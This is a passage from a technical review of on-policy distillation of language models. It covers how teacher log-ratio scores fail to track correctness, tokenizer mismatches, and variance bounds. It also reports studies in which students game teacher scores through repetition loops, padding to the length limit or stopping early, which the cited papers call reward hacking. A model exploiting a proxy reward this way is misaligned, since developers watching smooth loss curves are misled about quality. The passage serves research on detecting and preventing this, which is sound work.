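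In the main experiment, an 800-million-parameter teacher wrote one summary per prompt, and a 250-million-parameter student trained repeatedly on this fixed set. As the student got closer to the teacher, it first got closer to the oracle too and then moved away from it, so a plot of the two distances formed a U. The move away from the oracle came late in training, and with only one to three passes over the data, the distance to the oracle remained stable.

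The effect disappeared when the student trained on fresh responses at each step, whether the teacher or the student wrote them, and both distances kept falling. The same contrast appeared on all three datasets and when the student trained on forward KL, reverse KL or a Jensen-Shannon loss, a symmetric relative of the two. The distance to the teacher also provided a warning sign that needs no oracle. In the runs with fresh responses, it fell along a straight line on a log-log plot, as a power law would. In the runs on fixed data, it departed from that line at the same time as the hacking occurred.

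Tiapkin and colleagues identify low data diversity as the main cause of the hacking. To test this, they kept the total number of responses fixed but used either half the prompts with two responses each or a fifth of the prompts with five each. The training loss and the distance to the teacher hardly changed, but the distance to the oracle got worse, so a developer watching only the teacher's scores would have missed the problem. Diversity had almost no effect in translation, possibly because the short sentences had little variety to lose. Enlarging the dataset by writing two or three responses for every prompt reduced the hacking.

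When the student wrote fresh responses for 10% of the batches, its distance to the oracle levelled off instead of rising. At 50%, the hacking disappeared, and at 90% the run looked nearly identical to one with only fresh responses.

Some of the supporting runs are less clear evidence of teacher hacking. With a 250-million-parameter teacher and a 77-million-parameter student, the distance to the teacher stagnated rather than fell. Tiapkin and colleagues still count this as a sign of teacher hacking, although it does not strictly meet their definition. With the 800-million-parameter teacher and the same student, the distance rose slightly, and they classify the result as ordinary overfitting.

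The study used no outcome reward and didn't define a correct answer; it measured only closeness to the oracle. It therefore can't show whether a verifier would have prevented the U-shaped curve. By the argument above, a verifier could have helped only where moving away from the oracle also meant getting answers wrong.

The result for fresh responses also does not guarantee that OPD is safe. A student that moves steadily toward a flawed teacher, and gets closer to the target along the way, shows no teacher hacking by the definition, but if it ends up matching the teacher, it has all of the teacher's errors. The experiments also used short texts, with summaries of at most 128 tokens, and a student has far more room to influence the teacher's scores in a reasoning trace of many thousands of tokens. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) has since reported hacking in fully on-policy runs, where students lowered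 their divergence from the teacher by producing repetitive text.

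## Why teacher scores can fail to track correctness

In the formulas above, $e$ stands for everything the teacher's reward gets wrong. During training, this error appears as scores that are too high or too low on particular rollouts. A teacher can give high probability to a plausible but wrong solution, and low probability to a correct solution that uses an approach the teacher rarely uses.

Suppose the student solves a counting problem by listing every case, where the teacher would normally use a formula. If the student gives a typical token of the list probability 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.3, the log-ratio is −0.69, and training makes a correct solution less likely. In another rollout, the student uses the formula but miscounts by one. The teacher gives those tokens probability 0.8 and the student gives them 0.6, so the log-ratio is +0.29, and training makes a wrong solution more likely.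 If both models give the wrong solution the same high probability, the log-ratio is zero, and, as *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues, 2026) points out, reverse KL then provides no signal to correct the error.

Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, turn this into a test for whole rollouts. They average the teacher log-ratio over a rollout's tokens and count a conflict with the verifier when the average is negative on a correct rollout or positive on a wrong one. Conflicts were common throughout training, and dropping those rollouts raised a 4-billion-parameter student's average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 40.7 to 45.9. Using a similar test, Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that the share of tokens in rollouts without a conflict fell from about 90% to 70% during training.

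The sign of a rollout's average score is a crude measure, though. Averaged over the student's own samples, the log-ratio equals minus the reverse KL, so it can never be positive overall. A teacher whose scores were unrelated to correctness could therefore give nearly every rollout a negative average, which would match the verifier's result on wrong rollouts and conflict with it on correct ones. Comparing the average scores of correct and wrong rollouts removes this bias.

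### Informativeness and the four-teacher experiment

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, make that comparison with a quantity they call *informativeness*:

$$\mathcal{I} = \mathbb{E}\big[\bar R \mid \text{correct}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\bar R \mid \text{incorrect}\big]$$

Here $\bar R$ is the mean teacher log-ratio over a rollout's tokens. Suppose a student writes two correct and two incorrect rollouts. One teacher gives the correct rollouts $\bar R$ values of −0.10 and −0.20 and the incorrect ones −0.30 and −0.40. Its informativeness, the average $\bar R$ of the correct rollouts minus that of the incorrect ones, is −0.15 − (−0.35) = +0.20. A second teacher gives the correct rollouts −0.40 and −0.50 and the incorrect ones −0.20 and −0.30, so its informativeness is −0.20. Both teachers give all four rollouts negative scores, but training on the second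 teacher's scores penalizes the correct rollouts more than the incorrect ones.

Wang and colleagues distilled four teachers, one at a time, into Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model with no training beyond pretraining. Two were Alibaba's released Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and the other two were the same models after further training with GRPO. The distillation used mathematics problems, with one rollout per prompt and log-ratios clipped to a fixed range.

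| Teacher, strongest first | Informativeness during training | Result for the student |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-GRPO | Negative throughout | Near 2% on AIME 2025 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-GRPO | Negative, then positive | Best final accuracy |
| Qwen3-4B | Near zero | Fast early gains, then a plateau |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Near zero | Fast early gains, then a plateau |

The strongest teacher, Qwen3-4B-GRPO, gave the worst result. It averages 65.4 over seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.2 for Qwen3-1.7B-GRPO, but the student trained with it barely changed its score on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the student's correct solutions differed so much from the teacher's own that the teacher scored them lower, relative to the student's probabilities, than the incorrect ones. Each update therefore moved the student away from its few correct solutions, and with OPD alone there was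 no other reward to counteract this.

The smaller GRPO teacher also began with negative informativeness, so a run can recover from a negative start. The log-ratio may reflect differences in both style and quality. As the student picks up the teacher's style, the style differences would shrink and the quality differences would begin to determine the sign. If the gap between student and teacher is too wide, the student may never reach that point. Wang and colleagues did not check which tokens carried the negative signal, so this explanation remains a guess.

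The 2% figure needs caution because the same paper's main results show the same teacher and student reaching 9.4% on AIME 2025 with plain OPD and 13.5% with clipping. These scores are hard to reconcile with a run that stayed near 2%. Over all seven benchmarks, the student averages 26.7 with the larger GRPO teacher and 28.1 with the smaller one under plain OPD, and 28.1 and 28.6 respectively with clipping. The results still support a weaker but striking claim, that a teacher scoring 15 points higher produced a student that was no better.

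The ranking of the teachers changes with a stronger student. When Wang and colleagues started from the released Qwen3-1.7B instead of the base model, the larger GRPO teacher gave better results on three of four competition benchmarks, all except HMMT. The averages were 34.4 and 33.4, a difference they call decisive, but I would conclude only that the larger teacher was no longer a handicap.

### Overlap between teacher and student

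*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo et al., 2026) measures the distance between the models more directly. At each position in a student rollout, it compares the student's list of most probable next tokens with the teacher's, usually 16 tokens each. The *overlap ratio* is the fraction of tokens that appear on both lists, averaged over positions. This ratio rose steadily in successful runs, in one case from 72% to 91%, but stagnated from the start in failing runs.

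Another experiment, with Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student, compared two teachers with roughly equal benchmark scores. One was the released Qwen3-4B with its long reasoning mode switched off, and the other was trained with GRPO from the 4-billion-parameter base model. The GRPO teacher had a higher initial overlap with the student and produced a more accurate student. The overlap curves converged later in training, but the difference in accuracy remained.

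The teachers' different starting models may explain why this result seems to contradict the four-teacher experiment, in which a 4-billion-parameter GRPO teacher was the worst choice. That teacher started from the released Qwen3-4B, which had already been through Alibaba's own post-training, whereas the teacher in Li and colleagues' experiment came from a base model, like the student. A teacher's starting model shapes how it writes out its reasoning, and may matter more here than its size or the use of reinforcement learning.

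A closely related teacher can also fail if it has nothing new to teach the student. Li and colleagues tried two teachers for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by distillation. When the teacher was the same model after further reinforcement learning, the student closed more than 80% of the performance gap between them. The student did not improve with the second teacher, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model from the same distillation recipe, even though that model scored slightly higher than the first teacher.

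They then swapped the roles, making the 1.5-billion-parameter model with extra reinforcement learning the student and its own earlier checkpoint the teacher. The student lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. With the 7-billion-parameter model as teacher, the student fell to the same level along almost the same path, even though this teacher scored higher than the student. The two teachers, both DeepSeek models, had nearly the same effect, so the larger one's higher benchmark scores seem to come from abilities that its token probabilities on a small model's text do not reflect.

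Li and colleagues offer two remedies for low overlap:

- A *cold start* fine-tunes the student on text the teacher wrote before OPD begins. They used 200,000 teacher solutions, followed by OPD on about 30,000 prompts. The student began OPD with higher overlap and ended with higher accuracy than one that went straight to OPD. However, the comparison student never trained on those 200,000 solutions, so some of the gain may come from the extra data and not from better OPD.
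- Matching the prompts to the teacher's training is cheaper. Changing only the instruction around each problem, to the wording used in the teacher's reinforcement learning, raised the share of the teacher's performance that the student recovered from roughly 80% to 85%. Using the same problems as well also helped, but it made the student's output much less varied, so Li and colleagues suggest mixing in other problems.

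The second remedy also exposes a weakness in the overlap ratio. Training on the teacher's own problems gave lower overlap than training on other problems, even though accuracy was higher, because the student had concentrated its probability on fewer shared tokens. The ratio counts shared tokens but doesn't measure how much probability they carry, so anyone monitoring a run should track that too.

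### Good scores for rollouts, poor scores for tokens

Li and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the mean log-ratio separates correct rollouts from incorrect ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 means no information. The successful teacher reached 0.73 and the failing 7-billion-parameter teacher reached 0.75, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that informativeness determines whether a teacher succeeds.

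Values near 0.7 may be typical. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found 0.704 and 0.690 for two other teachers, though it used probability differences instead of log-ratios and had only 17 correct rollouts among 120. So a teacher can rank whole solutions fairly well and still not improve the student. Li and colleagues suggest that the failing teacher's token scores are individually large but point in inconsistent directions, so they cancel when the optimiser adds them up. The gradients in that run were small, which fits this explanation, but Li and colleagues have not tested it.

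OPD trains on tokens, so the ranking of whole rollouts may simply be the wrong thing to measure. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, a study from Apple, tested single tokens. At a given prefix, they had the student continue many times from each likely next token and counted how often it reached the right answer. Write $P_j$ for the success rate after token $j$ and $p_j$ for the student's probability of choosing it. To raise the chance of success, training should change the logit of token $j$, the raw score behind its probability, in proportion to

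$$p_j\,(P_j - \bar P)$$

where $\bar P$ is the average success rate at that prefix. The OPD update has the same form, with the teacher log-ratio in place of $P_j$. The cosine between the two vectors of changes is 1 when the teacher pushes in exactly the helpful direction, 0 when its push is irrelevant and −1 when it is exactly wrong.

Many disagreements between teacher and student have nothing to do with success. Suppose the student chooses between "so" and "therefore" with equal probability and solves the problem 60% of the time after either, so the ideal change to their logits is zero. If the teacher's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the log-ratios are +0.59 and −1.61, and OPD changes the logits by +0.55 and −0.55, a substantial update that has no effect on accuracy.

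Armandpour and colleagues tested students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, using eight teacher set-ups and two short-answer benchmarks, BoolQ and MMLU. The mean cosine ranged from 0.028 to 0.058 on incorrect rollouts and from 0.001 to 0.012 on correct ones. With only two possible tokens, the cosine must be +1 or −1, so a mean of 0.058 would correspond to a teacher that pushes the student in the right direction 53% of the time.

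The true figures are probably somewhat better, because some success rates were estimated from as few as 20 continuations, and noise in the estimates pulls the cosine toward zero. But noise alone would not obviously explain why the scores were more useful on incorrect rollouts. That difference was statistically clear in three of the four combinations of student and benchmark, and a few case studies on AIME 2025 problems showed the same pattern. On a correct rollout the student is already choosing well, so the teacher is left correcting mostly style.

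### Prefixes the teacher would not have written

Because OPD uses the student's own prefixes, the teacher has to score positions it would rarely reach itself. Older forms of distillation had a similar mismatch, but it affected the student instead of the teacher.

A common test for this is to cut a student rollout short and let the teacher finish it. Li and colleagues did this with student rollouts longer than 16,000 tokens. The teacher's accuracy was 0.37 higher than the student's after a 1,000-token prefix, but 0.02 higher after a 16,000-token prefix. *Less is More* (2026) calls this effect "off-policy teacher decay", and *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that it was pronounced on rollouts that end in a wrong answer.

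Part of this decline results from the test's design. If the teacher takes over after the student's last token, the answer is already the student's, so the lead must eventually reach zero. A long prefix may also contain an error that any model would be unlikely to recover from. Finishing a solution is also a different task from scoring one, so a teacher could give a wrong step a low probability and still fail to recover from it.

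Better evidence that text unfamiliar to the teacher is a problem in itself comes from *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026), which kept the teacher fixed and changed only the model that wrote the prefixes. An 8-billion-parameter teacher scored a 4-billion-parameter student's next steps. The student learned most when the teacher had written the prefixes, and less when a larger or stronger model had. If only the quality of the prefixes mattered, those from the stronger model should have worked at least as well.

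The teacher's distributions also change along the rollout. *ADWIN* (2026) found that they spread over more tokens at later positions, and that nearly every rollout soon contains a token outside the teacher's list of likely ones. After that token, the teacher is scoring a continuation of text it would not have written. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes the same problem outside mathematics, in role-playing models, where a student that has not yet learned the teacher's style produces prefixes the teacher would be unlikely to write.

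Unreliable scores late in a response can damage the whole run. Li and colleagues trained the same student with six limits on response length. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens worked best. At 10,000 and 15,000, the overlap ratio dropped sharply late in training. In the 15,000-token run, the student's output became erratic first at the end of its responses, then progressively earlier in them as training continued.

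Teacher and student can disagree most at the start of a response. *O²PD* (2026), with a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher, found the lowest overlap between their next-token predictions in the first 20% of the response. Early on, many approaches are open, and the models' predictions differ. Later, the preceding text largely determines what follows, so the models agree on the next token whether or not the solution is good, which makes late agreement weak evidence of quality. Training only on the early part of each response also raised the overlap in the later part, which suggests that much of the late scoring is unnecessary.

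*Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) changes the teacher instead. It gives the teacher a prefix from a student rollout, lets it finish the solution, and trains it with an outcome reward. The reward depends only on the final answer, so the teacher can drop the student's line of reasoning when it is wrong. This requires a round of reinforcement learning on the larger teacher model, and the prefixes used for training become outdated as the student improves.

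### What one token's score leaves out

Fu and colleagues examined the teacher's scores. Their student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and their teacher was OpenThinker3-7B, the same model fine-tuned on long reasoning traces. At the first training step, most of the tokens the student sampled had a negative log-ratio.

Sampled tokens often get negative scores because the student tends to choose tokens it rates more highly than the teacher does. In the earlier example, where the student's probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the teacher's were 0.25, 0.6 and 0.15, 70% of draws get a negative log-ratio. Applying the same penalty to every token would do no harm on average, since pushing down all the options equally leaves their probabilities unchanged. But each update uses only one draw per position, so the effects don't fully cancel. Fu and colleagues argue that the few tokens with positive scores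 then dominate training, and that many of them are filler words and short stock phrases.

In one rollout, the student fell into a loop, repeating the same words. The teacher gave the repeated tokens about the same probability as the student did, so the log-ratio stayed near zero and the loop went largely unpenalised. This happened because, after a phrase has appeared several times in a row, almost any language model gives the highest probability to repeating it again. The teacher would be unlikely to start the loop, but its next-token probabilities inside the loop barely reflect that.

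The same problem appears in several forms in a longer rollout from another run. The student reached a usable answer but kept writing, then produced strings of "wait", and finally drifted into malformed text in another language. The teacher still assigned high probability to many of these tokens. These cases were hand-picked, so they show that the failure happens but not how often.

Fu and colleagues also grouped the log-ratios by position and found that several later groups had a wider spread, with more extreme negative values. Since the log-ratio has no lower limit, a few tokens with such values can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones in the same update.

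### When the models split text differently

Some penalties come from how text is split into tokens, not from what it means. A *tokenizer* is the part of a language model that splits text into tokens, and two models may split the same text differently. In Fu and colleagues' example, the student writes `<think>`, the tag that opens a reasoning passage, as three tokens: `<`, `think` and `>`. The teacher usually starts the tag with the token `<th`, so it can give the student's `<` a low score even though the resulting text is the same.

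Suppose the student and teacher are both almost certain to write the same tag, but the student begins it with a lone bracket token and the teacher with a longer token. The student gives the lone bracket a probability of 0.95, while the teacher gives it only 0.001. The log-ratio is ln(0.001/0.95) ≈ −6.9, about ten times the penalty for a token that the teacher considers half as likely as the student does. Training would therefore discourage the student from writing a tag that the teacher would also have written. Similar mismatches arise for the marker that ends a response, and these affect response length.

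When the mismatch affects only a few special tokens, the simplest fix is *masking*, which removes those tokens from the loss. For models whose tokenizers differ throughout, *SimCT* (2026) treats different vocabularies and different token boundaries as separate obstacles.

*SimpleOPD* (2026) compares probabilities only where both tokenizers split the text the same way. *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* (2026) has a strict version that similarly uses only single tokens covering exactly the same text in both models. These rules avoid false penalties but leave the other tokens without a direct comparison.

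*Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) tries to keep more of the teacher's information. The method matches each token in the teacher's vocabulary to the longest student token it starts with, and adds the teacher token's probability to that student token's target. If "bell" is the longest match for two teacher tokens with probabilities of 0.17 and 0.09, the student's token "bell" gets a target of 0.26. The lone bracket in the example above would get the probability of the longer token that begins with it, which would mostly remove the false penalty.

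### Why OPD still scores tokens one at a time

Many of these problems come from judging each token in isolation. The exact gradient of the reverse KL, as noted earlier, also credits a token with all later log-ratios, but it has a much worse variance bound. To see where the bounds come from, let $R_t$ again be the teacher log-ratio of token $t$, let $g_t = \nabla\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})$ be the direction that makes the token more likely, and let $T$ be the length of the rollout. The exact and the token-level updates are

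$$\hat g_{\text{seq}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\sum_{t'=t}^{T} R_{t'}\Big)g_t, \qquad \hat g_{\text{tok}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t\, g_t$$

The token-level version drops every term in which a later log-ratio multiplies an earlier token's direction, which is the source of its bias.

To bound the variance, assume that every log-ratio has absolute value at most $B_R$ and every $g_t$ has length at most $B_g$. The token-level update is a sum of $T$ terms, each of length at most $B_R B_g$, so its length is at most $T B_R B_g$. Its variance cannot exceed its mean squared length, so the variance is at most $T^2 B_R^2 B_g^2$. In the exact update, each of the $T$ directions multiplies a sum of up to $T$ log-ratios, so the update's length can grow as $T^2$ and the bound on its variance as $T^4$. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens multiplies the token-level variance bound by 100 and the exact one by 10,000.

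These are worst cases, and real variance should grow more slowly because log-ratios of mixed sign partly cancel. Fu and colleagues checked the direction of the effect in a toy problem where a small network moves a point along a line toward a target. They multiplied each later log-ratio by a factor $\gamma$ for every step of distance, so that $\gamma = 0$ gives the token-level update and $\gamma = 1$ gives the exact one. In several runs, the variance was at least ten times higher when $\gamma$ was 0.75 or 1 than at smaller values. At $\gamma = 1$, the point often drifted away from the target. The network has about 4,000 parameters, so these results illustrate the effect but don't measure what happens in a language model.

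Even the exact update would not restore the link between teacher scores and correctness. It credits each token with the sum of the later log-ratios, so it penalizes a token for low scores later in the rollout. This helps if those scores reflect a mistake. But the later log-ratios are close to zero in a repetition loop and mostly negative on an ordinary path, so the sum could favor the token that starts the loop.

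### Comparing more than one token

Fu and colleagues therefore keep the token-level update but use a version of top-K OPD. They take the set $S$ of the teacher's 32 most probable next tokens, rescale both models' probabilities to add up to 1 within it, and minimise

$$\sum_{v\in S}\hat p^S(v)\log\frac{\hat p^S(v)}{\hat p^T(v)}$$

where $\hat p^S$ and $\hat p^T$ are the rescaled student and teacher probabilities. Fu and colleagues also sample rollouts with *top-p* sampling, which excludes the least probable tokens and so keeps the prefixes closer to ordinary text.

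| Method | AIME 2024, one attempt per problem | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 13.3 | 28.2 |
| Sampled-token OPD | 10.0 | 36.4 |
| Sampled-token OPD with masking | 26.7 | 40.7 |
| Top-K | 23.3 | 41.7 |
| Top-K with masking | 23.3 | 41.5 |
| Teacher | 53.3 | 56.0 |

Masking accounts for much of the improvement, but it makes almost no difference when the comparison covers a list of tokens. This fits the tokenizer explanation, because a mismatched token matters much less when it is one of 32 tokens compared or is absent from the list.

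The differences are less certain than the averages suggest. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the jump from 10.0 to 26.7 is five more problems solved in a single attempt. That jump accounts for 3.3 points of masking's 4.3-point gain. When Fu and colleagues averaged over 32 attempts, sampled-token OPD scored 20.4 there, so the 10.0 was probably bad luck. Using 20.4 instead would raise sampled-token OPD's average to 38.5 and cut top-K's lead from 5.3 points to a little over 3.

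The 32-attempt scores also depend heavily on the sampling. Top-K with ordinary sampling scored 17.7, below sampled-token OPD. With top-p sampling it reached 23.6, compared with 21.6 for sampled-token OPD under the same sampling. One possible reason is that the top-K loss ignores how much probability the student gives to tokens outside the teacher's list. For example, the student might give 0.4 to an unlisted token and split the remaining 0.6 evenly between the two listed tokens, which the teacher also rates equally. After rescaling, the two models' probabilities match and the loss is zero, although the student will produce the unlisted token 40% of the time. Top-p sampling keeps the rarest unlisted tokens out of the rollouts, but the loss does not make them less likely.

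Fu and colleagues also tried adding the student's sampled token to the list, which would partly close this gap. When they trained on mathematics alone, this gave the best average, 42.9. But when training alternated between mathematics and a household task in a text-based game, the mathematics average fell to 26.9, below the untrained student's, while the standard list still gave 41.7. They don't have a firm explanation for the drop.

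Other groups have found less benefit from longer lists. Li and colleagues, using DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model as the student, saw no clear advantage over sampled tokens for lists of 4, 16 or 64 of the student's likely tokens, and a list of one did worse. This is similar to the mixed results from Lin and colleagues described earlier. But Fu and colleagues also found that top-K raised the success rate on a shopping task from 50.0% to 57.8%. The teacher and student there came from the same base model, so tokenizer mismatch should have been minor. Top-K seems worth trying when sampled-token training is unstable or the models' special tokens differ, and probably adds little otherwise.

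Even the best of these students stayed about 13 points below the teacher on the five benchmarks. Including more tokens in the loss improves the comparison at each prefix but doesn't change the prefix itself. Inside a repetition loop, the student and teacher both put nearly all their probability on the same next token, so the divergence is close to zero whether the loss covers one token or the whole vocabulary.

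## How students exploit teacher scores through length and repetition

The teacher gives repetition loops scores close to zero and most of a student's normal text negative scores, so loops are among the student's higher-scoring outputs. Several groups have seen students produce more of this text as training continues, until most responses run to the length limit. Wang and colleagues also describe the opposite failure, in which the student stops after a sentence or two.

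### Padding and stopping early

Wang and colleagues blame both failures on averaging. The mean log-ratio $\bar R$ of a response depends on its length $T$ as well as its content. Suppose the reasoning ends at token $T_0$ with a total score of $A_{\text{core}}$, and filler text follows. The average is then

$$\bar R = \frac{A_{\text{core}}}{T} + \frac{T-T_0}{T}\,\bar R_{\text{filler}}$$

For example, a wrong solution of 100 tokens might have scores that add up to −50, an average of −0.5 per token. If the student adds 900 filler tokens that score −0.01 each, the total falls to −59 but the average rises to −0.059.

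OPD's stated objective sums the reverse KL over the whole response, so by that measure the padded response is worse. Training can still favour it, depending on how the code averages the loss. The GRPO-style loss that many OPD runs reuse divides each response's loss by its own length, so that long and short responses count equally. Each of the 100 bad tokens then gets a weight of −0.5/1,000 in the padded response, compared with −0.5/100 in the short one. This does not reinforce the filler tokens themselves, because each token is credited only with its own log-ratio. But the updates discourage short wrong answers ten times more strongly than padded ones, so padded answers could gradually replace them.

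A student can also raise its average token score by stopping early. Many solutions open by restating the problem, and teacher and student tend to agree on that text. If the first 20 tokens score +0.05 each and the next 480 tokens of reasoning score −0.2 each, the average falls from +0.05 to −0.19. A response that ends after the restatement keeps the higher average.

This argument leaves out the score of the token that ends the response. If the student stops with probability 0.5 at a point where the teacher would stop with probability 0.0001, that token scores −8.5, and the short response's average score drops to −0.36, which is worse than finishing. Stopping early should raise the student's average score only when the teacher also finds the ending plausible, or when the training code ignores or clips the score of the end token.

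Wang and colleagues' training curves show both failures. When a released Qwen3-1.7B student learned from the GRPO-trained 4B teacher, its responses grew until they reached the length limit. Accuracy collapsed because the truncated responses contained no valid answer, yet the average advantage kept rising. When Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned from the GRPO-trained 1.7B teacher, its responses shrank late in training to short, safe text that also had a high advantage.

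A rising average is weaker evidence of an incentive than it seems, because near-zero tokens raise the average whatever made the response longer. The timing of the collapse is also unclear. In the same paper's main results, the base student with the 1.7-billion-parameter teacher averages 28.1 over seven benchmarks, well above the 22.4 it reaches with GRPO alone, so the 28.1 presumably comes from before the collapse or from another run.

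As remedies, Wang and colleagues tried two ways of limiting extreme scores. Clipping cuts every log-ratio off at a fixed minimum and maximum. Log compression shrinks large values but keeps their order:

$$\tilde R_t = \text{sign}(R_t)\,\log(1+|R_t|)$$

This turns −0.5 into −0.41 and −10 into −2.4, and hardly changes −0.01. The average scores for Qwen3-1.7B-Base were as follows.

| Method | GRPO-trained 1.7B teacher | GRPO-trained 4B teacher |
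|---|---|---|
| Plain OPD | 28.1 | 26.7 |
| OPD with clipping | 28.6 | 28.1 |
| OPD with log compression | 30.4 | 26.8 |

The better remedy depends on the teacher. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger teacher's extreme scores mix information about correctness with irrelevant preferences, so clipping them helps, while the smaller teacher's extreme scores are worth keeping in a milder form. With the larger teacher, clipping also gave shorter responses than plain OPD.

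However, neither remedy removes the advantage of padding. In the example above, the short response averages −0.41 after log compression, and adding 900 filler tokens still raises the average to −0.05. Clipping helps more if a few extreme tokens cause the low total. If five tokens at −10 make up the whole −50, clipping at −2 leaves a total of −10, and padding then raises the average by 0.08 instead of 0.44.

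### A collapse with a smooth loss curve

Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, compared a run that worked with one that collapsed. In the successful run, the student was DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model and the teacher was JustRL-1.5B, the same model after further reinforcement learning. In the other, Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned from Qwen3-4B with its long reasoning mode off. Both runs lasted 100 rounds of 256 rollouts, with length limits of 16,384 and 8,192 tokens respectively. The results on the AIME problems from 2024 to 2026 were:

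| Model | Accuracy | Mean length in tokens | At the length limit | Severely repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-1.5B teacher | 39.3% | 9,300 | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its student before OPD | 20.9% | 11,190 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Its student after OPD | 37.1% | 9,720 | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B teacher | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its student before OPD | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Its student after OPD | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

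The loss and the average advantage settled smoothly in both runs, so a developer watching only those curves would have seen nothing wrong. Accuracy even rose slightly in the collapsed run, but almost all of that run's responses reached the length limit. The teacher's own responses rarely did, and they never showed severe repetition.

To find out where the behaviour came from, Cui and colleagues sampled responses from the students before training, ranked them by average teacher advantage and split them into ten equal groups. JustRL-1.5B gave its highest scores to responses that were shorter and more often correct. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher, accuracy was close to zero in every group, and the highest-scoring groups contained the longest and most repetitive responses. Teachers from the same family with 8 and 30 billion parameters showed a similar pattern. One of the top-scoring responses consisted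 almost entirely of a meaningless fragment repeated 2,043 times.

A teacher model's own writing is a poor guide to how it scores a student's worst responses. The teacher would rarely start a repetition loop itself, but once a student's response is in one, the teacher scores the repetition higher than a weak base model's ordinary attempts.

### The selection gap

Cui and colleagues then measured how far training had moved the student toward the teacher's ranking. They took a fixed set of responses from the untrained student and computed each one's negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is higher for less probable text. The *selection gap* compares how this value changed for the tenth of responses that the teacher scored lowest and the tenth it scored highest:

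$$\Gamma = \text{mean}\,\Delta\text{NLL}_{\text{lowest tenth}} - \text{mean}\,\Delta\text{NLL}_{\text{highest tenth}}$$

If the NLL rises by 3 for the low-scoring responses and falls by 1 for the high-scoring ones, the gap is 3 − (−1) = 4. A positive gap means that training has favoured the responses the teacher scored highly. The gap reached 0.07 in the JustRL run and about 26 in the Qwen3-4B run. The runs used different students and prompts, so the ratio of the two gaps means little, but the collapsed Qwen3-4B student had clearly learned the teacher's ranking.

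Cui and colleagues call the collapse *reward hacking*, meaning that training raises a measured reward while the quality it should represent gets worse. The student learned to follow the teacher's scores closely, but those scores already favoured bad text before the first update. The trained student's responses were also highly probable under the untrained student, so training had amplified an existing behaviour instead of producing a new one.

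The term describes the text better than it describes the accuracy, which rose from 0.2% to 5.4%. If the target is correct answers, the run also doesn't strictly count as teacher hacking, because the student moved slightly toward that target.

If training amplifies bad rollouts, removing them should help. Cui and colleagues tested this by masking the loss on responses that reached the length limit, with everything else unchanged. Responses first grew longer, as in the original run, but then the run recovered. With the 4-billion-parameter teacher, masking raised average accuracy over AMC 2023 and three years of AIME from 10.16% to 13.24%, a gain of 3.08 points. With the 8- and 30-billion-parameter teachers, the gains were 0.51 and 2.58 points. These are small differences on small samples. On AIME 2024, for example, masking with the 4-billion-parameter teacher raised the number of correct responses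 from 4 to 10 out of 120.

*Supervised warm-up* prevented the collapse. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the student on solutions before OPD, so it rarely wrote the repetitive text that the teacher scored highly. It reached 16.38%, the best result of the comparison. But the fine-tuned student was also stronger before OPD began, so its 6.22-point lead over the collapsed run reflects both the avoided collapse and the stronger starting point.

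### How repetition takes over

The rankings explain which rollouts OPD favours, but in Cui and colleagues' run the repetitive ones were rare at first. Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying OPD*, studied how repetitive text can suddenly take over. They trained three student-teacher pairs, using Qwen2.5-Math students with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. To detect repetition, they compressed the last 10,000 characters of each long response and counted the response as repetitive if those characters shrank by more than a factor of ten.

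In all three runs, accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, improved gradually at first, and repetition was close to zero. Then, within about 30 training steps, the share of rollouts that hit the length limit rose to nearly 100%, and 30% to 60% of rollouts became repetitive. Accuracy dropped at almost the same step, though the teacher and the loss had not changed.

The explanation is in the form of the OPD update, which Luo and colleagues write as

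$$g \propto \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_\theta},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\big[R(s,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid s)\big]$$

where $R(s,y)$ is the log-ratio of token $y$ at prefix $s$, and $d_{\pi_\theta}$ describes how often the student reaches each prefix. The contribution of repetitive text depends on both its score and its frequency. Repetitive tokens had higher scores than ordinary ones throughout training, but while they were rare this hardly mattered. Once they became more common, each update made further repetition more likely, and the next batch contained more of it.

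After the collapse, repetitive tokens made up about 30% of the text, and Luo and colleagues report that these tokens had an average advantage four to nine times that of other tokens. With a factor of five, repetitive tokens would contribute about 5% of the combined advantage when they are 1% of the text, and 68% when they are 30%. The factor is only a rough guide because it implies that both averages are positive, whereas exact sampling from the student should make the overall average zero or negative. Clipping or another implementation detail may have affected the factor.

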